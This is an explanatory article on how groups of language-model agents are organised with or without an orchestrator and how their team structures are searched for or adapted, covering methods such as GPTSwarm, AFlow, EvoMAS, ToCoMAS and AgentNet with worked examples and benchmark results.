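# Evolutionary and decentralised coordination in groups of language-model agents, and its effects on behaviour and failure

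## What it means for a group of agents to be decentralised or to evolve

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents that work on a task together and exchange messages or share a workspace. The agents here run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They need an arrangement for splitting the work, sharing results and deciding when the job is done. Researchers call the system decentralised if the agents make these decisions among themselves instead of leaving them to a central controller. If the arrangement changes through search or experience, researchers often call it evolving. A system can be decentralised without evolving, or evolve under a central controller.

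### One task, with and without an orchestrator

An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts: the model that does the reasoning, a set of actions (calls to tools such as web search or code execution), a memory, and a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. On each pass the model reads the history and issues a tool call, and the surrounding program adds the call and its result to the history. An agent that criticises and corrects its own work still counts as one agent, because it does so within a single loop.

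Suppose an investor wants a short report on a listed company, and three agents are available. One can read the company's accounts, one can search the news, and one can write the report.

In the centralised version, the investor's request goes to a fourth program, the orchestrator, which splits it into parts. It asks the accounts agent for three years of revenue and debt figures, and the news agent for lawsuits and changes of management. Both report back to the orchestrator. If a newspaper gives a debt figure that differs from the one in the accounts, the orchestrator can compare the two and order a second check before passing anything to the writer. It then reads the writer's draft and accepts it or sends it back. The three workers never need to communicate with each other. *InconLens* (2026) similarly describes an orchestrator that sets intermediate goals, assigns subtasks, follows progress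 and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop, and so has a global view of the task.

Without an orchestrator, the request goes directly to one of the agents, say the news agent, which does the part it can and passes the rest to the accounts agent. Each sends its findings to the writer. The two debt figures will be noticed only if the writer happens to compare them or the other two agents read each other's notes. No agent is responsible for declaring the report finished, so the group needs a rule for that, such as a vote, a fixed number of rounds, or letting the writer decide.

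### Topologies as sets of links

A system's topology is the graph of which agents can send information or work to which others. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write the four common topologies as sets of one-way links, so the links are easy to count.

| Topology | Links | With 3 workers | With 10 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 0 | 0 |
| Centralised | Orchestrator to each worker, and back | 6 | 20 |
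| Decentralised | Every worker to every other worker | 6 | 90 |
| Hybrid | Both of the above | 12 | 110 |

If three workers each communicate only with an orchestrator, there are three links, the same number as if the workers all communicated directly with each other. With ten workers, there are 10 links under an orchestrator and 45 if every pair of workers is connected. A decentralised system can have fewer than 45, since it doesn't require every pair to be connected.

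The labels are less standard than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues took their topologies from Kim and colleagues, but "independent" means different things in the two papers. In Kim and colleagues' version, each agent sends its output to an aggregator, which concatenates the outputs without comparing them. In Lu and colleagues' version, the system returns the first successful attempt, so something outside the agents must determine whether an attempt succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) distinguishes six recurring topologies and notes that production systems typically combine two or three of them.

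A graph of links also leaves out information that agents pass indirectly, such as by writing to a shared file. It doesn't show which agent is in charge either, because a hub that only relays messages would have the same graph as an orchestrator that gives orders. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing what the agents do). Their decentralised teams debate in rounds until they reach a consensus, while agents in other systems called decentralised hand tasks on without any debate.

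### Decentralised in what respect?

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes coordination as centralised when one controller keeps planning, assignment, review and aggregation. A system can decentralise some of these functions without the others. Most of what matters about a system described as decentralised is therefore who divides the work, who routes it, who judges success and who holds the memory.

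Dividing and routing are easy to confuse because an orchestrator usually does both, but either can be centralised without the other. An orchestrator could divide the company report into ten pieces and post them on a list from which the workers pick, which would centralise division but not routing. Alternatively, agents could split tasks as they see fit while a central dispatcher finds an agent to take each piece.

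Judging success is the decision most likely to stay central unnoticed. In *AgentNet*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present a system in which agents pass tasks to one another without an orchestrator, yet they define its goal as the highest score on an evaluation function that comes with the tasks. This is hard to avoid, since a group can't learn from success without some signal of it. Naming one agent as responsible doesn't change much by itself. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) built a framework in which each role carries a tag from management practice, and at most one role may be tagged as accountable for the result. Moving that tag changed outcomes only where the procedure sent the finished work through the tagged agent, and then only because a different model ended up doing the work. They acknowledge that their samples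 were small, but it is plausible that a title has no effect unless its holder handles some of the work.

A group with no leader can still have a centralised shared memory. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran a flat team of coding agents that coordinated through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, to avoid collisions. Twenty agents slowed to the effective output of two or three because most were waiting, and some crashed while holding the lock. The file had become the kind of bottleneck and point of failure that critics attribute to orchestrators, even though the team had no orchestrator.

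Cursor later gave the agents separate roles. Planners and sub-planners created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Neither "centralised" nor "decentralised" describes this arrangement well, because several agents divided up the work but only one decided whether it was finished.

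Peng and colleagues tried to capture the whole range in one parameter, *d*. At *d* = 0 a controller-led group handles the entire request, and at *d* = 1 a peer group does. In between, a coordinator splits the request into pieces and sends each one to the peers with probability *q*, and otherwise to the controller-led group. Up to *d* = 0.5 the pieces are small and *q* = 2*d*; above that they are larger and *q* = 2*d* − 1. The peers can therefore expect 60% of the pieces at both *d* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.8, but the pieces are larger at 0.8. The parameter is useful for experiments, but a single number leaves out much of how a group is organised. At *d* = 0.99 nearly everything goes to the peers, yet the coordinator still makes the first split and assembles the final answer.

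Independence from people is also distinct from decentralisation. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to work on a shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler. The team was autonomous, but an orchestrator and its workers can also run unattended, so the absence of a human supervisor does not show whether a group has a centre.

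### Two senses of "evolve"

In the strict sense, borrowed from biology, evolution needs a population of alternatives, variation among them, selection of the better ones, and inheritance, so that new members resemble the survivors. To evolve the team that writes the company report, a developer would keep perhaps twenty versions of it, with different instructions and links. Each version would write reports on companies whose facts the developer already knows. The developer would score the reports, discard the worst half of the versions, make new ones by altering or combining the rest, and repeat.

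Many papers use "evolve" for a simpler process, adaptation by feedback, in which a single team does a job, gets feedback and changes. In AgentNet, for example, each link's weight is a running average of how well past handovers went, and the system cuts a link if its weight drops too low. The cutting can be seen as a sort of selection, but there are no rival networks and no offspring.

The surveys of the field mostly use definitions wide enough for both. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, write self-evolution as

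S⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Γ(S⁽ᵏ⁾, H⁽ᵏ⁾),

where S⁽ᵏ⁾ is the whole system at generation *k* (agents, environment, communication rules, topology and policies), H⁽ᵏ⁾ is the record of past runs and the feedback on them, and Γ is whatever procedure turns these into the next system. No population appears in the formula. They add the condition that the expected score over a range of tasks should not fall from one generation to the next. That is best read as an aim, since a real system only ever sees a sample of tasks and can easily get worse on the others. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, likewise count any agent that changes its parameters, context, tools or topology in the light of its own experience so as to do better later. Population-based methods are one of their three families, next to learning from rewards and learning from demonstrations. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM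 Agent Systems* (2026) is stricter on a different point: the agent itself must decide when to change and what to change, without a person approving each step.

As a result, papers can classify the same method differently. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* classes GPTSwarm, which treats a team of agents as a graph and searches for a better graph, as an "evolving population", while Qi and colleagues list it under reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Qi and colleagues also include a table of twelve methods that change how a team is organised. They mark six as central and only two, AgentNet and SelfOrg, as fully decentralised, and both of those adapt by simple update rules. The only method that uses an evolutionary algorithm, EvoAgent, is in neither group. On that evidence, "decentralised evolutionary coordination" usually means decentralised coordination that adapts.

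With a population, the developer can compare finished candidates and test the winner before anyone relies on it, whereas feedback changes the working team itself unless somebody stops the process.

### When the structure changes

A second way to sort these systems is by when their roles and links can change. The company-report team would look different under each of the four possibilities, most of which occur both with and without a central controller.

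| When | In the company-report team | With a controller | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by hand | A developer writes the roles and links once | The orchestrated teams of Kim and colleagues | Their all-to-all debate teams |
| Searched for before use | A program tries many teams on practice companies and keeps the best | MASS | None among the twelve methods |
| Updated between tasks | After each report, links that worked gain weight | Puppeteer | AgentNet |
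| Rebuilt during a task | Halfway through, the team adds a legal specialist | EvoMAC | SelfOrg |

The systems named in the lower three rows come from the same table by Qi and colleagues. MASS alternates between improving the agents' instructions and searching for a topology. Puppeteer trains a central routing policy by reinforcement learning. EvoMAC adds and removes agents in response to compiler errors, and SelfOrg redraws the graph every round from the agents' assessments of each other's contributions.

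A system can fit more than one row. Puppeteer's policy improves from task to task and also picks a new path through the agents within each task. A system can also change rows. Peng and colleagues let AgentNet build up experience on a set of training questions, then loaded that experience and kept it fixed throughout each round of tests, so AgentNet was decentralised but not evolving during testing.

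Whether a change outlasts the task also matters. Teams rebuilt during a task usually dissolve when it ends, so the next report starts from the same place as the last. Qi and colleagues count this kind of rebuilding as self-evolution. That fits awkwardly with Gao and colleagues' criterion that a change must persist, although they too have a category for adaptation within a task. Changes made between tasks are designed to carry over, so later reports are written by a somewhat different team.

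### The reasons for decentralising, and the doubts

Yang and colleagues give the standard case against a controller, which is that the whole system stops if it fails or is overloaded, whereas peers can carry on without a missing member. But if only one agent can read accounts, losing that agent stops the report under either arrangement. A controller also makes it harder to scale the system because every result passes through it, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that the controller's limits can become bottlenecks for the entire system. Yang and colleagues also appeal to privacy. If the accounts agent belonged to a bank and the news agent to a publisher, each firm might not want to open its files to a controller run by the other, but might let its own agent keep the files in-house and send out only what a task requires.

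Agents in a decentralised group may duplicate work. Two peers may both look up the debt figure because neither knows that the other has it. An orchestrator does not always prevent wasted work. In a crafting game based on Minecraft, Kim and colleagues saw orchestrated teams assign one agent to research a recipe that any agent could look up instantly, and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. A more serious concern is that a peer group may lack a global view. Any group of agents loses some information when it condenses what it knows into messages, and a peer group may have no place where the remaining information is brought together. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) acknowledges that a central controller can be a single point of failure and a source of delay, but warns that systems without robust orchestration risk fragmented reasoning, missed contradictions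 and limited accountability. It also says that central control gives people clear points at which to intervene.

Cursor eventually replaced the locks on its shared file with a simpler, more robust scheme in which agents could read freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent read it. The flat team still did poorly. Its agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead, and none took responsibility for a piece of work from start to finish. Cursor then switched to planners and workers. This is one company's account of its own experiment, without a controlled comparison.

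## Searching for a team structure before it is used

A developer who wants a better company-report team can try different teams by hand or write a program to do it. The program needs a description of the team that it can edit. This can be a list of the agents, with each one's model, tools and instructions (its prompt), plus the links between them. It can also be code that calls language models in some order.

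The search starts from one or more existing teams and repeats the cycle of making variants, scoring them on practice tasks and keeping the better ones. It ends after a set number of rounds or once the scores stop improving. There are too many possible teams to try them all. The six possible links among three agents give 2⁶ = 64 topologies, but the 90 among ten agents give about 10²⁷, not counting changes to the prompts.

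### Learned link probabilities

Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, dealt with these numbers by giving each possible link a probability. In each round the program draws several teams at random, including each link with its current probability and leaving out any link that would send messages round in a circle. It runs and scores the teams, then adjusts the probabilities with REINFORCE, a standard rule from reinforcement learning:

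θ ← θ + α · (1/M) · Σ u(Gᵢ) ∇ log p(Gᵢ)

Here θ is the list of link probabilities, M is the number of teams drawn, u(Gᵢ) is the score of team Gᵢ, p(Gᵢ) is the probability of drawing that team, and α sets the size of the step. For a single link with probability θ, the last term is 1/θ if the team has the link and −1/(1 − θ) if it doesn't.

Suppose the link from the news agent to the accounts agent starts with a probability of 0.5, and the program draws four teams. Two have the link, and both write a correct report (score 1). Of the two without it, one succeeds and one fails (score 0). The four teams contribute +2, +2, −2 and 0, an average of 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the link's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The link may have had nothing to do with the successes, so the method needs many rounds.

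In one experiment, Zhuge and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary agents and agents instructed to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A majority vote decided the group's answer. After 200 rounds, the search had undone the damage, and the group did about as well as one ordinary agent. Seven agents with different roles beat the single agent by 2.1% (± 1.1%).

On small crosswords, Zhuge and colleagues raised accuracy from 46.5% to 57.5% in ten rounds of optimisation. Because more links mean more computation, they also tested random teams with the same average number of links, which scored 51.0%. They concluded that the choice of links mattered as well as the number. But the 6.5-point gap could easily be chance, since the standard errors on the two scores are 2.75 and 5.5 points. They also optimised and evaluated the teams on the same 20 puzzles. When a team returned several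 solutions, they counted the one with the most correct words, which can't be identified without the answer key.

These experiments ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and are now mainly of historical interest. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), which introduced MASS, compared it with GPTSwarm and found that optimising the links mostly saved computation, while better prompts improved scores more. Newer methods also no longer use one set of links for every task. G-Designer generates the links for each task from descriptions of the task, the agents and their tools, according to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026). MaAS learns a probability distribution over whole designs, as *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) describes it.

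### Tree search over workflows written as code

A plain graph of links is a clumsy way to express an instruction such as "if the program fails its tests, try again". *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents each workflow as code, which handles conditions and loops easily. These workflows are predefined sequences of model calls, so their steps are simpler than the agents described earlier, which choose their own actions.

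AFlow uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and its children are edited versions of it. The search begins with a nearly blank template. In each round it chooses a workflow to edit from among the best so far and the original template, with probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

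where n is the number of workflows to choose from, sᵢ is the score of workflow *i* and s_max is the highest score. The first part gives every workflow an equal chance and the second favours high scores. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4. If three workflows score 90, 88 and 80, and the scores enter the formula as percentages, their chances are about 61%, 31% and 8%. The weakest therefore still gets an occasional turn, in case it leads somewhere better.

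A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiments, then writes the new version. Its prompt contains the chosen workflow, the earlier changes to it and whether each one helped, and a log of the workflow's answers next to the correct ones. The model makes one change, such as rewording a prompt or adding a vote among several answers. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on a set of validation problems and records the average score. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the average score of the best workflows stops rising.

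Some of the changes a search tries make the team worse. In a search on school-level maths problems, one round added a reviewer that altered answers without redoing the reasoning, and accuracy fell. Another added a step that rephrased each problem but put too much weight on the word "discount". The search keeps earlier versions in a tree, so it could go back to one that worked.

Zhang and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset for the search and kept the rest for testing. With GPT-4o-mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3% over six datasets. The best hand-designed method, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, averaged 76.0%, and ADAS, an earlier search over code, averaged 67.2%. Zhang and colleagues report AFlow's 4.3-point lead over the hand-designed method as a relative improvement of 5.7%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, AFlow scored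 94.7% and the best hand-designed method scored 91.6%, a difference of about four of the 131 test problems.

The workflow also depended on the model used in the search. The workflow AFlow found for HumanEval with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% on that model but 90.8% on GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the voting method. A developer who switches to a new model may therefore have to search again.

In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), an outside group reports paying about $44 for a 20-round AFlow search. That comes to 44 cents a task if the resulting workflow handles 100 tasks, and less than half a cent if it handles 10,000. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* sensibly recommends that developers report the cost of a search and how many requests will reuse its result.

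Most of AFlow's successors search a wider range of designs. AFlow uses building blocks that its designers chose, such as "review and revise", whereas *A²Flow* (2025) adapts them automatically. *Maestro* (2025) optimises the graph together with each agent's model, prompt and tools. *FlowScout* (2026) includes steps that call tools and uses records of past tasks to guide the search.

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) collects 28,568 workflows from searches on 26 reasoning tasks and looks for design choices that reliably help. It keeps all workflows from the same search together in the training, validation or test set. This is a good precaution because workflows from one search can be near-copies, and testing a rule on near-copies of the workflows it was learned from would make it look better than it is.

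### Populations with mutation and crossover

*EVOAGENT* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary terms more directly. In one example, the task is to plan a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400, with accommodation that allows pets. EvoAgent starts with one agent, which drafts a plan. In the crossover step, a language model reviews the draft and updates the agent's settings to address weaknesses in the plan. In the mutation step, it creates new agents that differ from their parents, in this case one each for accommodation, transport and hotels. A quality check discards the hotel agent because it duplicates the accommodation agent. The remaining agents each produce a plan, and a language model merges these plans with the previous plan.

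With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 60.5% to 77.0%. The method is only loosely evolutionary, though. Its quality check tests whether a new agent resembles its parents and differs from them enough, but not whether it does the job better. In the puzzle experiment, the population was one new agent in each of three rounds.

A closer match to the biological idea is the system that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, developed at Amazon Web Services. EvoMAS evolves whole teams, including their links, where EvoAgent evolves individual agents and combines their answers in a fixed way. (An unrelated system, also called *EvoMAS* (2026), builds its workflow while the task is under way.) Hu and colleagues start with a pool of published human designs, such as debate, peer review and majority voting. For each new task, a language model that they call the meta-model picks a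 few teams from the pool and adapts them. EvoMAS runs these teams on the task and then creates new ones in two ways:

- Mutation changes one kind of component in one team, such as its prompts, models, tools or links. The meta-model reads a record of the team's attempt and tries to fix the main weakness.
- Crossover takes all the links from one team and mixes the agents' settings from two. A company-report team with good links could in this way acquire another team's better accounts agent.

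Another language model scores each attempt, and EvoMAS subtracts a penalty for cost. The team with the best result handles the task and joins the pool, so EvoMAS can build on it for later tasks.

Hu and colleagues compared EvoMAS with alternatives given similar amounts of computation, so their evidence is stronger than most of the 2024 results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, EvoMAS teams running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 42.7% with 29 million tokens (chunks of text that models read and write). A single agent that kept trying with the same budget solved 33.6%, and choosing the best of ten separate attempts reached 37.8% with 40 million tokens. The meta-model was by default the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, so some of the advantage over the single agent may have come from using a better model. But in another comparison, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet served as both the meta-model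 and the teams' model, EvoMAS still led, 79.1% to 71.4%.

The starting pool made a large difference. On a set of hard reasoning problems, five steps of evolution reached 47.6% from the usual pool but only 33.5% from an empty one. Three steps from the usual pool did slightly better than five, at 49.1%. Agent-generated pools came within 1.7 points of the usual one, so the starting teams didn't have to be designed by humans.

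### Keeping the parts of a team compatible

Changing one part of a team can break another. Suppose a search moves the job of checking the debt figure from the accounts agent to the news agent. The news agent now needs the tool that reads accounts, access to earlier notes about the debt, and a way to send the result to the writer. If the search changes only the prompts, the new team will fail even if moving the job was a good idea.

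*Topological Coherence for Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToCoMAS, a system built to prevent this. It starts from a graph of the steps in a task and works out which tools each step needs. It groups related steps into areas of responsibility and assigns each area to an agent that has the tools for it. Wherever a step in one agent's area depends on a step in another's, ToCoMAS requires a handoff between the two agents. Agents can see their own notes, but need permission to see those of others. If an area passes to a different agent, the notes for that area move too.

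After each task, a controller proposes a change to this arrangement. ToCoMAS checks that every step still has one capable owner, that the necessary handoffs exist and that memory access matches the division of responsibility. If the new arrangement passes, it is tried on the same task and kept for later tasks only if its reward beats the old one's by a set margin. Because ToCoMAS adapts between tasks, it isn't purely a search before use.

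Zhao and colleagues compared the full system with a version whose structure stayed fixed. They used WorkBench, a set of office tasks, and CoMemBench, which tests how well agents pass on work and keep misleading material out of it. These are the results with the model Qwen3.8-27B:

| Measure | Fixed structure | Evolving structure |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBench tasks completed | 71.2% | 77.7% |
| CoMemBench tasks completed | 10.6% | 14.3% |
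| CoMemBench steps completed | 40.1% | 41.6% |
| Required handoffs that succeeded | 47.8% | 51.0% |
| Steps still correct after the addition of a misleading item | 80.8% | 84.9% |

Evolution improved ToCoMAS on every measure, but most of its lead over EvoMAS came from its original organisation. With the same model, EvoMAS completed 59.1% of the WorkBench tasks. The fixed version of ToCoMAS scored 12 percentage points higher, and evolution added 6.5 points, or about 45 of the 690 tasks. These are single figures, without a range across repeated runs. Several of the same researchers also created CoMemBench, which supplies the graph of steps that ToCoMAS needs.

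The figures come from the first attempt at each task, before any feedback on it, so successful retries don't count. The decision to keep a change is less reliable because it depends on one more attempt at one task, and the new arrangement may have succeeded by chance.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Luck has a larger effect when a search compares many teams. Suppose a developer scores twenty candidate teams on 50 problems, and that every one of them would be right 70% of the time in the long run. The expected score is 35 out of 50, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2 problems, or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best team will therefore appear to be about 82% accurate:

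70% + 1.87 × 6.5% ≈ 82%

The search seems to have raised accuracy by 12 points, but all the teams are equally good, so the winner's expected score on new problems is still 70%. With 500 practice problems instead of 50, the winner would score about 74% on them.

In a real search some teams are better than others, so picking the highest scorer is still sensible, but the developer shouldn't trust its score. Related teams also tend to fail on the same problems, which makes the effect smaller than in the example. Running each team five times, as AFlow does, averages out variation between runs, but not the luck of which problems are in the set.

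A fresh test set solves this if the developer doesn't also use it to choose between winners. AFlow's held-out problems meet that condition, but GPTSwarm's crosswords don't. EvoMAS instead has a language model that doesn't know the correct answers choose the winning team, so a benchmark's answer key can't inflate the score. Hu and colleagues found that choosing with the correct answers would have added only 1.5 to 3.4 points.

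A fresh test set doesn't help if the problems don't require teamwork. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that the usual short questions in maths, coding and general knowledge don't require it. On these questions, teams found by search score at most a few points higher than a single agent that votes over its own answers.

### A central designer and an incomplete score

Even a flat team usually has a central designer. In the debate design in EvoMAS's pool, six agents all exchange messages for three rounds before a moderator writes the answer. The debaters are peers, but the meta-model controls whether they are used and can change their prompts, models and links. GPTSwarm's optimiser likewise sets the probability of every link between agents that have no orchestrator. Central designers are common because the search has to compare candidates' scores, and the simplest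 way is to collect them in one place.

The designer's remaining role after the search limits how decentralised the resulting team can be, and this role varies between systems. AFlow's optimiser has no role once the workflow is in use. EvoMAS's pool settles down after about 300 to 400 tasks, but the system must still select a team for each new task, so an important decision remains centralised.

Whoever runs the search also chooses the score, and the search has no reason to preserve anything that doesn't affect it. AFlow's search optimises task performance, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the cost of the resulting workflows separately. EvoMAS includes cost in its reward:

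reward = judge's score − β × (tokens + 1,000 × seconds)

The result depends on β, the weight the reward gives to token use. Hu and colleagues tried values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, so a million extra tokens could lower the reward by 0.01 to 1. Accuracy varied by only 1.1 points over that range. The token penalty covers running the team but not the meta-model's own work, which used 7.7% of all tokens.

Safety is easier to miss, because the practice tasks may never test it. The company-report team might include an agent that stops confidential documents from reaching the writer. If none of the practice tasks contains a confidential document, this agent uses tokens without improving any report, so a search that penalises cost will tend to remove it. The resulting team will look just as good on the practice tasks and cost slightly less to run.

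In some of Zhao and colleagues' results, two reasonable measures favour different systems. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an automatic design method called OMAC completed 56.9% of the steps in CoMemBench, compared with 44.4% for ToCoMAS. They then repeated steps that each system had got right, adding one misleading item to the material. OMAC still got 4.4% of its steps right, and ToCoMAS 76.5%. A search that scored teams only on completed steps would have ranked OMAC's team higher.

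The developer of the company-report team could put confidential documents into the practice tasks and penalise any leak. But the penalty is only one term in the score, so large enough gains on other terms can outweigh it. The developer could instead require every team to include the check, so that the search rejects any candidate without it. ToCoMAS applies this kind of fixed rule to memory access. Either method protects only against dangers the developer thought of, and a team that keeps modifying itself after the search can still lose safeguards it had when it was tested.

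## Passing tasks between peers and learning whom to trust

AgentNet, which Yang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses a single team of agents that changes as it does tasks, with no outside program comparing rival teams. The agents all start out linked to one another. After each task, the system updates a weight for each link, an estimate of each agent's skills, and each agent's memories of the steps it took, but it doesn't change the language models themselves.

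### One task through AgentNet

Each agent has a router, which decides what to do with a task, and an executor, which does the work. A language model runs both.

Suppose the request for a company report comes in. AgentNet first describes it as a capability vector, a list of numbers for how much of each skill the task needs. It uses preset rules for simple tasks, and for compound tasks a language model infers the numbers from the description. Every agent has a vector of the same kind for what it can do, and the task goes to the agent with the closest match:

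first agent = argmaxᵢ sim(c_task, cᵢ)

Here c_task is the task's vector, cᵢ is the vector of agent *i*, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and argmax picks the agent with the highest value. Suppose the report needs 0.8 of accounting, 0.5 of news search and 0.3 of writing. If sim is cosine similarity, a common measure with a maximum of 1, the accounts agent gets the task:

| Agent | Accounting | News search | Writing | Similarity to the task |
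|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| News | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Writer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

The accounts agent's router now has three options:

- Forward the whole task, unchanged, to another agent.
- Split the task, do the part that suits the agent's skills and pass on the rest.
- Execute the whole task without further help.

The router searches its memory for the past steps most similar to the current one. Each entry records a query, the work other agents had done by then, and what this agent did next. The router's model takes the closest few entries as examples, reasons about the task and picks an option. The executor uses a separate memory in the same way.

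In this case the accounts agent splits the task. It finds the revenue and debt figures, and AgentNet matches the remaining work against the other agents. The news agent is now the closest match, so it searches for lawsuits and passes the writing to the writer, which executes it. Each agent adds its results to a record that travels with the task, but not its reasons for splitting the work as it did. According to Yang and colleagues, this omission stops one agent's mistakes in dividing a task from spreading to others. A wrong debt figure would still reach the writer, which would know less about where it came from.

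In one of the paper's examples, a single agent gave the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about the correct order of adjectives. In a group of five, the first three agents each forwarded the question, the fourth split it and worked out the right option, and the fifth confirmed the answer. The group therefore made five routing decisions for one short question. The repeated forwarding also suggests that the initial matching didn't work well, since the first agent should have been the most suitable one.

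AgentNet's published pseudocode could not have produced this route. In the pseudocode, an agent that forwards a task sends it to the best match among the other agents. The first agent is the best match overall, so it would forward the task to the second-best match. If that agent also forwarded the task, it would send it back to the first. The pseudocode stops when a task returns to an agent that has already had it, so the question would have gone unanswered after two forwards. The working system must choose recipients differently, perhaps by having the router's model select one.

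### Updating links, skills and memories

After each task, AgentNet updates the weight of every link that the task used:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × S

S is a score for how well the handoff went, and the decay factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. The system periodically removes links whose weight has fallen to or below a cut-off.

Suppose α is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.25, and the link from the news agent to the accounts agent has a weight of 0.5. If every handoff fails (S = 0), the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.40, 0.32, 0.256 and 0.205, so the system cuts the link after the fourth failure. If the fourth handoff succeeds instead (S = 1), the weight recovers to 0.40, and the system cuts the link after three more failures.

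These values are only an example, because the May 2025 preprint doesn't give values for α or the cut-off. In its illustration of a five-agent network, all the links start at 1.00. With the other numbers unchanged, seven failures in a row would then cut a link. A higher α lets a link survive more failures. At α = 0.95, a link that starts at 0.5 survives 13, but the system is also slower to detect that a good agent has become unreliable.

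The result also depends on how S is calculated, which Yang and colleagues leave open. Suppose the news agent makes a sensible handoff to the accounts agent, but the writer then ruins the report. If S is the score of the finished report, the link between the first two agents loses weight because of the writer's mistake.

The capability vectors follow a similar rule:

new cᵢ = β × old cᵢ + (1 − β) × Δcᵢ

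Δcᵢ is the ability that the agent showed in the latest task, judged by the operations it completed and the quality of the results, and β is another decay factor. Suppose β is 0.9 and the accounts agent does perfect work on a task that involves only accounting. If skills it didn't use count as zero, its vector moves from (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.91, 0.18, 0.09). Its estimated ability to search the news falls even though the task didn't test that skill. The agent will then get slightly more accounting tasks and slightly fewer of the others. Agents can therefore drift into specialities without anyone assigning them, and early luck may determine which specialities they develop.

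Each memory has a fixed size. When it is full, the agent's model compares the new entry with the old ones and deletes whichever seems least useful, taking into account how often and how recently the agent has used each entry and whether it duplicates another.

### The label "fully decentralised"

Yang and colleagues call AgentNet fully decentralised, as do Qi and colleagues in their survey, and Peng and colleagues used it as the peer-run end of their scale. The label fits the choice between forwarding, splitting and executing a task, because each router makes that choice from the task and its own memories, and no orchestrator can overrule it.

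The label fits the choice of recipient less well. In the pseudocode, this step compares the task with the vectors of all the agents, including those with no link to the sender. The same comparison picks the first agent, before any agent has seen the task. Something must therefore keep an up-to-date list of every agent's skills. If a central directory does this, its failure would stop the whole system. If every agent keeps its own copy, each update has to reach all of them, and a firm that lends an agent to the group has to tell the others what that agent is good at.

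The role of the link weights is less clear. The system updates them and cuts weak links, but no formula uses the weights or the remaining links to choose where a task goes next. As written, the formulas would let an agent keep sending tasks along a link that the system had cut. Elsewhere, the preprint describes routers as choosing from a small set of predefined candidates, so the links may limit the choice in practice. That would make the routing more local, but two agents would then have no direct way to rebuild a cut link between them.

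The score also comes from outside the group, so AgentNet is more accurately described as peer routing with a shared directory and an outside judge.

This matters because results can depend on which decisions remain fixed. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared eight coordination protocols in an experiment with 25,000 tasks. A protocol that fixed the order in which agents acted, but let them choose their own roles, did 14% better than centralised coordination and 44% better than fully autonomous protocols. Good results from a partly decentralised system are therefore weak evidence for removing the remaining central control.

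### What AgentNet's results show

Yang and colleagues tested AgentNet with three agents on 140 maths problems (MATH), 100 reasoning questions (BBH) and 100 tasks that require calls to software tools (API-Bank). They compared it with five single-agent methods and four multi-agent ones. The table shows its accuracy next to that of the best alternative in each case.

| Model | Benchmark | AgentNet | Best alternative | Difference in problems solved |
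|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | MATH | 92.86% | 92.14% | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | BBH | 94% | 92% | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | API-Bank | 30% | 29% | +1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MATH | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BBH | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | API-Bank | 29% | 24% | +5 |
| Qwen-turbo | MATH | 81.43% | 82.14% | −1 |
| Qwen-turbo | BBH | 92% | 75% | +17 |
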